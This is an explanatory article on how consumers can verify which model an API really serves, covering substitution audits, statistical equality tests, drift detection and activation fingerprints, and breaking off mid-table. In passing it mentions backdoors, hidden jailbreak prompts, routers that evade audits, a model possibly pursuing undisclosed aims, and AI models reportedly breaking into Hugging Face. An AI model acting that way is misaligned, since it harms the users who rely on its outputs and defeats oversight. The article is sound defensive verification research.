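# Trusting outputs from AI systems whose training and evaluation you cannot inspect

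## What the user of another party's model cannot see

A large language model is a program that computes, word by word, how a text is likely to continue. The computation depends on the model's architecture, which sets the order of the calculations, and its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the output is useful. Anyone who has both can run the model, inspect its internals and test it for as long as they like. Most users have neither and reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another over a network and receives replies. Guan (2026) writes in *AEX*, a proposal for signing such replies, that the API boundary "still offers little direct evidence" that an output belongs to the request.

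The consumer relies on the model's answers, the provider runs the model, and the developer trained it. The provider and the developer may be different organisations. Requests often pass through an intermediary, which may be a reseller, a contractor, or a router. A router takes requests in one format and forwards them to many providers.

A ministry might use an allied government's closed model to decide which cargo containers to open at its ports. The model reads shipping records and gives each consignment a risk score from 0 to 100. A company in the allied country trained it, an agency of the allied government runs it, and a contractor sells access. Every Monday the ministry sends the week's records to the contractor's API, gets back a list of scores, and directs its inspectors to the highest-scoring consignments. Nobody at the ministry has seen the model's weights or helped test it.

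One consignment receives a score of 87. To act on that score, the ministry has to accept five claims, none of which it can check from the score alone.

- Identity: the model that produced the 87 is the one in the agreement, and not an older or cheaper one.
- Execution: that model ran as the provider stated, on the records the ministry sent and with the agreed settings, and its output arrived unaltered.
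- Origin: the company that the ally names did train the model, on the data that it described.
- Evaluation: the model took the tests in the ally's report and scored what the report gives.
- Behaviour: the scores are accurate, and the model serves no aim that the ministry does not know of.

A model's scores can be skewed even when the right model answered, it ran as stated, the account of its origin is honest and its test results are real. Suppose the training data cover years in which inspectors rarely searched the allied country's own exporters, so the model learned to score them low. If the test data have the same gap, neither the test results nor proof of which model answered would show the ministry that the scores are skewed.

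The answers the ministry receives depend on the whole served system, which consists of the weights, the number format in which the machine stores them, hidden prompts (instructions that the provider adds to each request), filters, tools, and the sampling settings that govern how the program picks among likely words. Even if the weights stayed the same, a single hidden instruction to treat a certain port as safe could change the 87 to a 20. In the list above, the weights fall under identity, and the rest of the served system falls under execution.

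### Names, hashes and signatures

A reply from a typical API is structured text with labelled fields. The "model" field contains a name, perhaps with a version date, but the last program to handle the reply can write any name there, and nothing in the format connects that name to the computation behind the answer. The ministry's contractor could forward the records to a cheap model and fill in the name of the expensive one with a line of code. Asking the model to name itself is no more reliable, because a hidden prompt can dictate its answer.

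Encryption in transit does not protect an exchange from a router that relays it, because a secure connection runs only from one machine to the next. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router ends the client's encrypted session and opens a second one to the provider. The router can therefore read the whole exchange, and the client cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute.

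A cryptographic hash identifies a model better than its name does. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight among billions produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files with the same hash. Two parties can therefore check whether their enormous files are identical by comparing 64 characters.

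To create a digital signature, the signer computes it from the data and a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the key's owner signed exactly those data. The check establishes who vouches for a statement but doesn't establish whether the statement is true.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes data without revealing them. A provider might hash its weights together with a long, secret random number and publish the result. If it later swaps the weights, the new file will not match the published value, but readers cannot use that value to reconstruct the model. The random number protects data that are easy to guess. Without it, anyone could hash all 101 possible values of a whole-number risk score from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

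Guan's proposal applies these pieces to a single exchange. In the ministry's case, the allied agency would hash the request it received and the scores it is returning, sign the two hashes together and attach the signature to the reply. The ministry would hash the records it sent and the scores it got, compare its hashes with the signed ones, and check the signature with the agency's public key. If the contractor had changed a record on the way out or a score on the way back, the hashes would not match. Contractors sometimes have good reason to alter a request, and AEX lets a trusted contractor sign a receipt for each alteration. Guan has tested a prototype in simulation. Guan acknowledges that even in a finished version, the signature would not show that the output is true, that no hidden prompt exists or that particular weights produced it, and that a dishonest signer's signature would show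 only that they signed.

Signatures also rest on mathematics that someone may yet break. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm, describes the findings as no immediate threat, and exempts the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rely on different mathematics. Three days earlier the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The NSA and other US offices said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026)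 reported in *The world is not ending*. AEX requires the signature algorithm Ed25519, which is not post-quantum, so a ministry that wants to hold a provider to its signature ten years from now should ask for a post-quantum scheme.

### Who might deceive or fail, and who has reason to be secretive

The provider has the most obvious motive to substitute a cheaper model, since every request costs it money to answer. It could charge for the named model but answer with a smaller one, or with the same model in a lower-precision number format. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this model substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

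An intermediary can do the same and more. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) studied malicious routers in *Your Agent Is Mine*. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that, of the 428 routers they measured, nine inserted malicious tool calls (instructions that the user's own software then carries out), two changed their behaviour to evade detection, and 18 abused credentials that passed through them. The researchers saw none of this behaviour in most of the routers. The evasive routers are more troubling because, as Xie and colleagues note, a router can make its changes only when a keyword appears or after a certain number of requests, and an auditor with a finite set of test queries will then see clean behaviour. A contractor who altered only one shipping firm's scores would be hard to catch that way.

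Models can also be exposed to intruders who have no contract with anyone involved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 AI models from OpenAI inadvertently broke into Hugging Face, a platform from which many organisations download models. A file altered in such a break-in would reach everyone who downloaded it, though the break-in itself does not show that any file was altered. The incident is also a reason to consider that a model itself can go wrong, separately from the people who run it. More often, a model will simply give a container the wrong score, which will look the same as a correct one.

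The developer may overstate its test results or misdescribe its training data. It could also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger known to whoever planted it.

Developers have commercial reasons to keep a model closed, so secrecy alone is not grounds for suspicion. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a rival can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, a practice known as distillation. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by China-based companies, which appears in the NSA's *News & Highlights*. Guarding against distillation makes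 verification harder, because detailed outputs that help an auditor, such as the probability the model gave to each word, also help a copyist.

The allied government has its own reasons for secrecy. Its training records may contain personal data or reveal how its services collect information, and a smuggler who had the weights could adjust a false manifest until the model gave it a low score. The cryptography findings are a real case of justified secrecy. The two companies will not publish their methods, so outsiders rely on people with better access. Constantin reports that one of them, Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was valid. Many honest providers will refuse any check that requires them to hand over the weights, so a consumer has to look for checks that require less access.

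### The shadow API audit

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that use their own credentials to sell access to proprietary models such as GPT-5 and do not document where they send requests. Customers use them because official access is expensive or unavailable in their region. Among papers at two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL, the audit found 92 projects whose code called a language model's API, and 21 of them used a shadow API. A search of the code-sharing site GitHub for the same services' addresses brought the total to 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Fifteen of the 17 services were run by individuals who did not transparently identify themselves.

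From September to December 2025, the researchers tested three of the services in depth, with eight models at each, for 24 endpoints in total. They put the same questions, with matching settings, to each endpoint and to the official API in three trials. To identify which model was answering, they used LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that sends chosen queries and compares the replies with those of known models.

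At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the replies best matched a model other than the one advertised. Two services selling "GPT-5" returned replies that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of them charged the full official price. A third service sold "GPT-4o-mini" at 9% above the official price, but its replies resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. Not every mismatch was a downgrade, since two services selling Gemini-2.0-flash appeared to supply the newer Gemini-2.5-flash, although one of them charged about seven times the official rate for it.

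Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on endpoints whose true model they knew. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At those rates, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, not eleven. But the two endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and a model that small should have done far worse. The services may have switched models between requests, or the fingerprint may have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution but not proof. Cai and colleagues go further and judge software-only detection "fundamentally unreliable".

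The model served as Gemini-2.5-flash matched the real model's fingerprint at all three services. Yet its accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, was about 37%, compared with 83.82% at the official API, and its accuracy on a legal test was 40 to 43 points lower. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the authentic model but cut its reasoning budget, which limits how much reasoning it can do before answering. If they are right, the services supplied the model they claimed to supply but did not run it as claimed.

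Safety results also differed. Under one attack that tries to coax harmful answers out of a model, Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 at the official API and about 0.67 at the shadow APIs. A safety researcher who used a shadow endpoint would have reported the official model as safer than it was. Paying more gave users no protection that the study could detect, though a regression on 24 endpoints could easily miss a modest effect.

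A study of three unofficial services over four months is weak evidence of how often a government contractor would cheat. The contractor works under an agreement and has more to lose, so nobody should apply the 45.83% figure to it. But the ministry, like the customers in that study, sees only a model name and a bill, while the contractor knows where each request goes. The checks available to the ministry test different claims.

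| Kind of check | Claims it can address | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests through the API | Identity and execution, as a matter of probability | That test queries get the same treatment as real ones |
| Recomputing a sample of answers | Identity and execution, for the sample | Whoever holds the second copy of the model |
| Zero-knowledge proof (shows that a computation on hidden weights was correct) | Identity and execution | That the committed weights are the right ones |
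| Hardware attestation (a chip's signed statement of what it loaded) | Identity and execution | The chip's maker and its physical security |
| Signed records of origin | Origin | The honesty of the signers |
| Verifiable evaluation | Evaluation | That the tests resemble the consumer's own work |
| Checking answers and comparing models | Behaviour, case by case | Unchecked cases, and errors that the models share |

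## Testing a model through its API

A consumer who can only send requests and read replies can still gather evidence about which model is answering. Most tests for this compare the replies with those of a reference copy, a copy of the named model that the tester knows is authentic and can run. Anyone with enough hardware can run a reference copy of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. For a closed model like the one that scores the ministry's containers, the tester usually has no reference copy, and the available tests show much less.

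Even with a reference copy, a tester learns little from comparing one answer from each system. A model usually draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, so the tester has to compare many answers.

### Two batches of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a standard statistical method, the two-sample test, to check whether an API serves the same model as a reference copy. The tester sends the same prompts with the same settings to both, collects a batch of answers from each, and asks whether both batches could plausibly come from one probability distribution.

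To measure how far apart the batches are, they used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Call the reference copy's distribution of answers to a prompt P and the API's Q, and let k be a kernel, a function that measures how similar two answers are. Then

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)]

Here E means an average, p and p′ are independent answers from the reference copy, and q and q′ are independent answers from the API. The formula adds the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

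Gao and colleagues' kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the reference copy always scores a consignment 87, while the API returns 87 half the time and 20 the other half. If each digit counts as a token, two reference answers always match in both digits, so their average similarity is 2. Two API answers match half the time, so their average similarity is 1. The average between a reference answer and an API answer is also 1. The MMD is 2 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 1. A kernel this simple can miss some differences between distributions, but a stricter one that counts only identical answers may have nothing to count in a small batch of long texts.

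Two batches of answers from the same model will also differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the tester can pool all the answers, shuffle them within each prompt, split them at random into two new batches and recompute the distance, perhaps a thousand times. The permutation p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original one. If 12 of 1,000 do, p is 0.012, and a tester who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms will conclude that the distributions differ. Some researchers add 1 to both counts so that p is never exactly zero, as in *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), which applies the same test to bacterial genes.

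The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against models that they had watermarked or quantised (stored with fewer bits per weight to save memory). Their test also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from the 32-bit original.

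"Model Equality Testing" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine providers in the summer of 2024, for four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of the published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, whereas fewer than one failure would be expected among 31 honest endpoints at a 1% false-alarm rate. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and on one task its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. A failure does not identify the cause, which could be a different model, heavy quantisation or a badly implemented sampling setting. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and says that no tested provider saw the results before publication.

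### The rank-based uniformity test

The MMD test sends each prompt several times, and a dishonest provider could watch for repeats and answer them with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, designed a test that needs only one API call per prompt and works with ordinary user questions. It moves most of the work to the reference copy:

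1. Send each of 100 prompts to the API once.
2. Run each prompt 100 times on the reference copy.
3. Score every answer with the reference copy. For each token in the answer, find its rank among all the tokens that could have come next, where rank 1 is the likeliest, and average the logarithms of the ranks.
4. For each prompt, compute r, the share of the 100 reference scores that lie below the API answer's score, breaking ties at random.
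5. Check whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the reference answers, so r is uniformly distributed. A substitute that often chooses tokens the reference copy ranks low will push the values towards 1. To measure unevenness, Zhu and colleagues used the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ ]²

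where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value of r. With 100 prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on, and the formula adds up the squared departures from them.

They limited the MMD test to the same 100 API calls, split into ten prompts with ten answers each. They ran both tests on a simulated provider that substituted anywhere from none to all of its answers. The table gives each test's average power over that range. A test that flagged substitution at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

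| What the provider served instead | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B in 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B in 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B in 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B in 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B in 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B in 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| The right model with a hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

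Both tests reliably detected a jailbreak prompt, which is an instruction meant to switch off a model's refusals. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit quantisation with 100 calls. The rank test detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. It was also the most powerful of the tests compared for detecting when a model had been replaced outright with one of four others.

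Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the test against a provider who knows exactly how it works. The test also needs the reference copy's token probabilities, which in practice limits it to open-weight models. A pass applies to the batch as a whole. *DiFR* (2025) explains that both tests check only whether outputs are consistent with the reference model's distribution, and do not reproduce the random draws behind a given answer. Neither test could show the ministry whether the right model produced its 87.

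### Classifiers, benchmarks and fingerprints

Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried a wider range of methods, mainly to detect quantisation. They trained classifiers to distinguish four models' text from that of their 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% with the same kind of classifier when the texts came from different models. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer, and questions about its size or precision got a correct answer less than 5% of the time.

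Benchmark scores barely changed either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. But an average over thousands of general questions is a poor guide to performance on a narrow task such as scoring cargo. Even if a consumer could reasonably accept so small a drop, a provider that charges for the full model and serves the 8-bit version has still broken its agreement.

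The MMD test did worse in Cai and colleagues' experiments than in Gao and colleagues' simulations. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from a quantised model. This is probably partly because Gao and colleagues' median power of 77.4% includes tests on 4-bit models and watermarks, which are easier to detect than the 8-bit models that Cai and colleagues used.

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, alongside the text. These are a stronger signal that a model has changed than the text itself, because they respond to small changes in the weights that rarely alter a word. However, they also vary a little with hardware and software, and a provider can stop returning them. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service did not offer them.

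Fingerprinting methods look for behaviour that is characteristic of one model, as LLMmap did in the shadow API audit. A developer can also implant a fingerprint. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes SimPrint, which hides a 64-bit signature in a model's answers to 192 ordinary two-choice questions. The developer edits the model so that about half of the answers change, and records the secret key with a timestamping service before release. To read the signature, the developer asks all the questions and decodes the answers with an error-correcting code. The code has 24 eight-bit symbols and can recover the signature when up to eight of those symbols are wrong.

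Hong and colleagues recovered the fingerprint every time from three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, even after fine-tuning, pruning, merging with another model and quantisation to 4 bits. The fingerprint shows which model the served one descends from, which is useful to a developer who wants to prove that someone copied its model. A consumer who wants the unmodified model needs a test that detects such changes, and a fingerprint that survives 4-bit quantisation cannot show that the provider didn't quantise.

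### Why a few substituted answers are expensive to find

A provider can also hide a substitute by using it for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantised 70-billion-parameter model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the quantised version, the MMD test's detection rate had fallen to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Suppose the named model scores 10% of a set of test consignments above 80, and a cheap substitute scores 30% of them above 80. If the provider always uses the substitute, a tester needs about 20 queries to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the provider uses the substitute for one request in ten, the overall rate rises only to 12%, and the tester needs about 1,500 queries. At one request in a hundred, the rate is 10.2%, and the tester needs about 140,000.

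The gap the tester is looking for shrinks in proportion to s, the substitute's share of the answers. The random error in an average of n answers shrinks only with the square root of n, so n has to grow roughly as 1/s² to keep the gap equally visible. The same holds for the MMD, because mixing in a share s of the substitute's answers multiplies the distance by exactly s². It also holds for the rank test, since Zhu and colleagues prove that the sample it needs grows as the inverse of a squared distance.

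How much this matters depends on the motive. A provider that substitutes 1% of its answers to save money saves at most 1% of its costs, so the most profitable frauds of this kind are also the easiest to detect. But a contractor bribed to clear one exporter's containers needs to change only a few scores a month. The ministry has the best chance of catching that contractor if it concentrates its test queries on shipments where someone would profit from tampering. If every score for that exporter comes from a substitute, about 20 queries on its consignments could be enough, provided the ministry thinks to test that exporter.

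### False accusations

A test can also fail an honest provider, for instance when the provider adds a hidden prompt. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked for hidden prompts by comparing the number of input tokens each provider reported with an independent count based on the model's official template. The format differed from the official template at 44% of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a widely used router, and some of those endpoints were adding hidden prompts.

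A further experiment used five open models with unchanged weights and varied only the added prompt. When the prompt was a single space, the MMD test wrongly reported a different model for three of the five. Across three prompts of different lengths, it made this error in 10 of 15 cases, and the rank test did in 8. These rates are rough because they come from only five models, but they are far above the 5% limit that both tests are supposed to guarantee.

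Whether such a result is false depends on the claim being tested. It was wrong as evidence about identity, since the weights were the right ones, but correct as evidence about execution, since the served system differed from the reference copy. A consumer who has an agreement about hidden prompts should want to know about the extra text.

Wang and colleagues designed their own test, AgentProv, to detect differences in a model's weights regardless of its prompt. It compares tool calls because some services return only those, so tests that compare text can't be used. AgentProv gives the model a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and a randomly ordered list of tools that would do the job equally well. Training gives models stable tendencies to choose some of these tools over others. An audit makes 20 requests 50 times each, tallies the choices, and measures the squared distance between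 the API's tallies and the reference model's. A permutation test sets the threshold for that distance.

The 1,000 queries cost well under $1 at typical prices. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and never rejected a model when comparing it with itself. In the hidden-prompt experiment, it was wrong in one of 15 cases. A substitute fine-tuned to imitate the original's choices passed on the requests used in its training but failed on new ones, so a tester should keep some requests private and replace them often. AgentProv also accepted a mix of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o as GPT-4o once the genuine model answered half of the requests.

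The feature that protects honest providers from false accusations can also let harmful changes go undetected. A hidden instruction to treat one port as safe would probably not change which calendar tool a model prefers, so the ministry's contractor could add one and still pass the test. AgentProv accepted seven of nine live OpenRouter endpoints, while the rank test accepted two and the MMD test one, but nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right.

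Differences in hardware and formatting cause further false alarms. A model's arithmetic changes slightly with the type of chip and with the other requests the machine is processing. Cai and colleagues switched off random sampling and sent 100 questions to several services, and the answers never exactly matched those from their local copy. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same Llama and Mistral models on two types of graphics processor, the MMD test reported a difference about 14% of the time, and the rank test 6% to 9%. The MMD test also rejected a Mistral endpoint in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

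A failed test is a reason to ask the provider questions. Before accusing the provider, a consumer should look at the raw replies, check the token counts and repeat the test.

### Closed models with no reference copy

The ministry has no copy of its ally's model and cannot run the rank test or compare the model with published weights. It can still check whether the model's outputs match across two access routes and whether the model changes over time.

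If the developer or its government runs an official endpoint, the tester can compare resellers against it. Wang and colleagues compared nine closed OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own API, and AgentProv found no difference for any of them. The ministry could ask the allied agency for occasional direct access and send the same records both directly and through the contractor. This would expose a dishonest contractor but not a dishonest agency, because both routes would lead to whatever model the agency chose to run.

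When two routes to the same model give different results, the cause can be hard to find. In June 2026 a researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview through OpenRouter and Google's own API at the same time. A panel of 11 other models judged that the replies complied with 57% of the requests on OpenRouter and 12% at Google. The researcher then compared two fixed routes within OpenRouter that both reported the same dated version of the model. Replies complied with 27% of the requests on one route and 2% on the other, by a stricter measure that undercounts replies written as ordinary prose. When the researcher sent two batches through a single route as a control, the gap disappeared.

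Those results show that a safety finding from one route may not hold on another, even when both report the same version. They cover only one model name and 100 prompts, and they do not establish that the weights differed, because a hidden prompt or different settings on one route could produce the same gap. Compliance on the dated version also fell from 57% to 19% over 12 days. Most of those days had only a single random draw, so the exact day-to-day changes are uncertain, but a consumer who had tested the model in the first week would have had an outdated result by the end of the second.

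Sudden changes of this kind can go unnoticed. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for weeks before the company found them (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

A consumer can monitor a model for drift by comparing its current answers with its earlier ones. This is very cheap where the API returns log probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They averaged each token's value over repeated requests and used a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods, which separates a lasting shift from the usual variation between requests.

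In trials on five small open models, this method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found an average of 2.2 likely changes per endpoint a year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. However, the method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned.

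For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely first token of the reply. If the model's internal scores for two tokens differ by δ, the higher-scoring one is e^(δ/T) times as likely to appear, where T is the temperature. Tied tokens therefore appear equally often at any temperature. If a small change to the weights opens a gap of 0.01, the split at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25% to 49.75%, which would take a very large sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio is e¹⁰, about 22,000 to one, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens now almost always produces only one.

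To find border inputs, the tester sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. Fewer than 1,500 requests were enough on most of the commercial endpoints tested. The method matched the accuracy of log probability tracking while reading only the text, and it cost a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. It was run on 131 live endpoints.

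Drift tests can show that a model's outputs have changed, but not whether the cause was an unannounced substitution, a routine update or a new graphics driver. They also miss a wrong model that the provider has served unchanged since the first day. They would be most useful to the ministry if it began monitoring on the day its ally's experts confirmed the installation and required the provider to announce every update. Any alarm that did not coincide with an announced update would then need an explanation.

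A tester could try to check the starting point itself by estimating the model's size. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) infer size from the log probability of each returned token and the time the first token takes to arrive. Their estimates of total size were off by about 53% on average for open models with more than 3 billion parameters. That might be accurate enough to catch a 9-billion-parameter model sold as one many times larger, but not to tell a 70-billion-parameter model from a 100-billion-parameter one. The method also needs more than 200 billion tokens for models of this size, which would cost the ministry over $200,000 at $1 per million tokens.

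## Recomputing a sample of the answers

The ministry cannot use statistical tests of an API to determine whether the right model produced its 87. Someone who holds the model's weights can come much closer by rerunning the logged request and comparing the results. The ministry can do this itself if the weights are open; otherwise, the developer has to trust someone else with a copy.

### Why two honest runs differ

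Requiring an identical answer can wrongly reject honest runs, which often differ even with random sampling switched off. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

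The order in which a language model adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of chips sharing the work. It also depends on how many requests other customers are sending. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many requests in one batch, and may divide long sums among a chip's cores differently when the batch is small. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

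When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are especially prone to this, because an early rounding difference can change the rest of the chain of thought. *DiFR* cites a test in which one model, with random sampling off, gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same input.

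Providers can remove some of this variation by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. In one test, described in an OpenAI forum discussion of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, every run then produced the same text, but the task took 42 seconds instead of 26. A different chip or software version can still change the result.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest responses from four open models. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one differing token. A verifier who insisted on exact matches would often accuse honest providers. The verifier needs to measure how much two runs differ and set a threshold for how much difference to accept.

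### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to each token. Once for every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer, because rounding disturbs the largest ones least. It fits a polynomial through their positions and values and stores the coefficients, which take 258 bytes. Storing all the last-layer activations for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 262,000 bytes.

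A model generates text one token at a time, but a verifier who already has the full answer can process every token of the prompt and answer in a single pass. The verifier then finds the 128 largest activations from that pass and compares them with the values that the polynomial gives at those positions.

Each value consists of an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if the mantissas of values with matching exponents differ by more than 10 units on average or by a median of more than 8.

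In honest runs on different graphics processors and software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when Ong and colleagues added a short hidden prompt telling the model to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed with a different model. The check made no errors in these experiments, but the researchers chose its thresholds after looking at errors from the same experiments, so the perfect score is weak evidence of the error rate on a new model or chip. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was small, and the researchers expect light fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be hard to detect.

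For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking took 81 milliseconds. In an earlier method, *SVIP* (2024), the provider runs a small extra network on the model's activations, and the network's output has to match a label that the verifier computes from the request and a secret. According to Ong and colleagues, this check takes only 5.6 milliseconds, but it needs 20 kilobytes per token, raises false alarms 3% of the time and misses 4.41% of substitutions. A trusted party also has to train the extra network for each model and keep the secret from the provider.

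A fingerprint shows that the named model processed the text, but it does not show that the model wrote it. *DiFR* points out that a provider could write any answer it liked, run the named model over it once and record genuine activations. In the ministry's case, the allied agency could replace the 87 with a 20, run the named model over the shipping record followed by "20", and pass the check.

### Replaying the random draw

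*DiFR* closes this gap by checking the random draw itself. To pick a token, many serving programs add a random number to the model's score for each candidate and take the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce them. For each token in the answer, the verifier computes

δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀)

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for candidate i, gᵢ is the random number for that candidate, T is the temperature and c is the token that the provider returned. If the verifier would have drawn the same token, δ is zero. Suppose the totals are 9.1 for "87", 9.0 for "86" and 4.0 for "20". An answer of 86 gives a δ of 0.1, which rounding might explain. An answer of 20 gives 5.1, which is much harder to explain that way.

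The provider stores only the tokens and the seed. The verifier caps extreme values of δ, averages the rest over a batch and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, it collects scores from honest runs on trusted machines and picks a value that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed. The verifier must therefore judge which runs count as honest. One common software library produced differences as large as those from storing part of the model's working memory in 8 bits, and the researchers left it out of their main honest set.

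The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest model tested. Each figure is the probability that a batch from the faulty system scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Working memory in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
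| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

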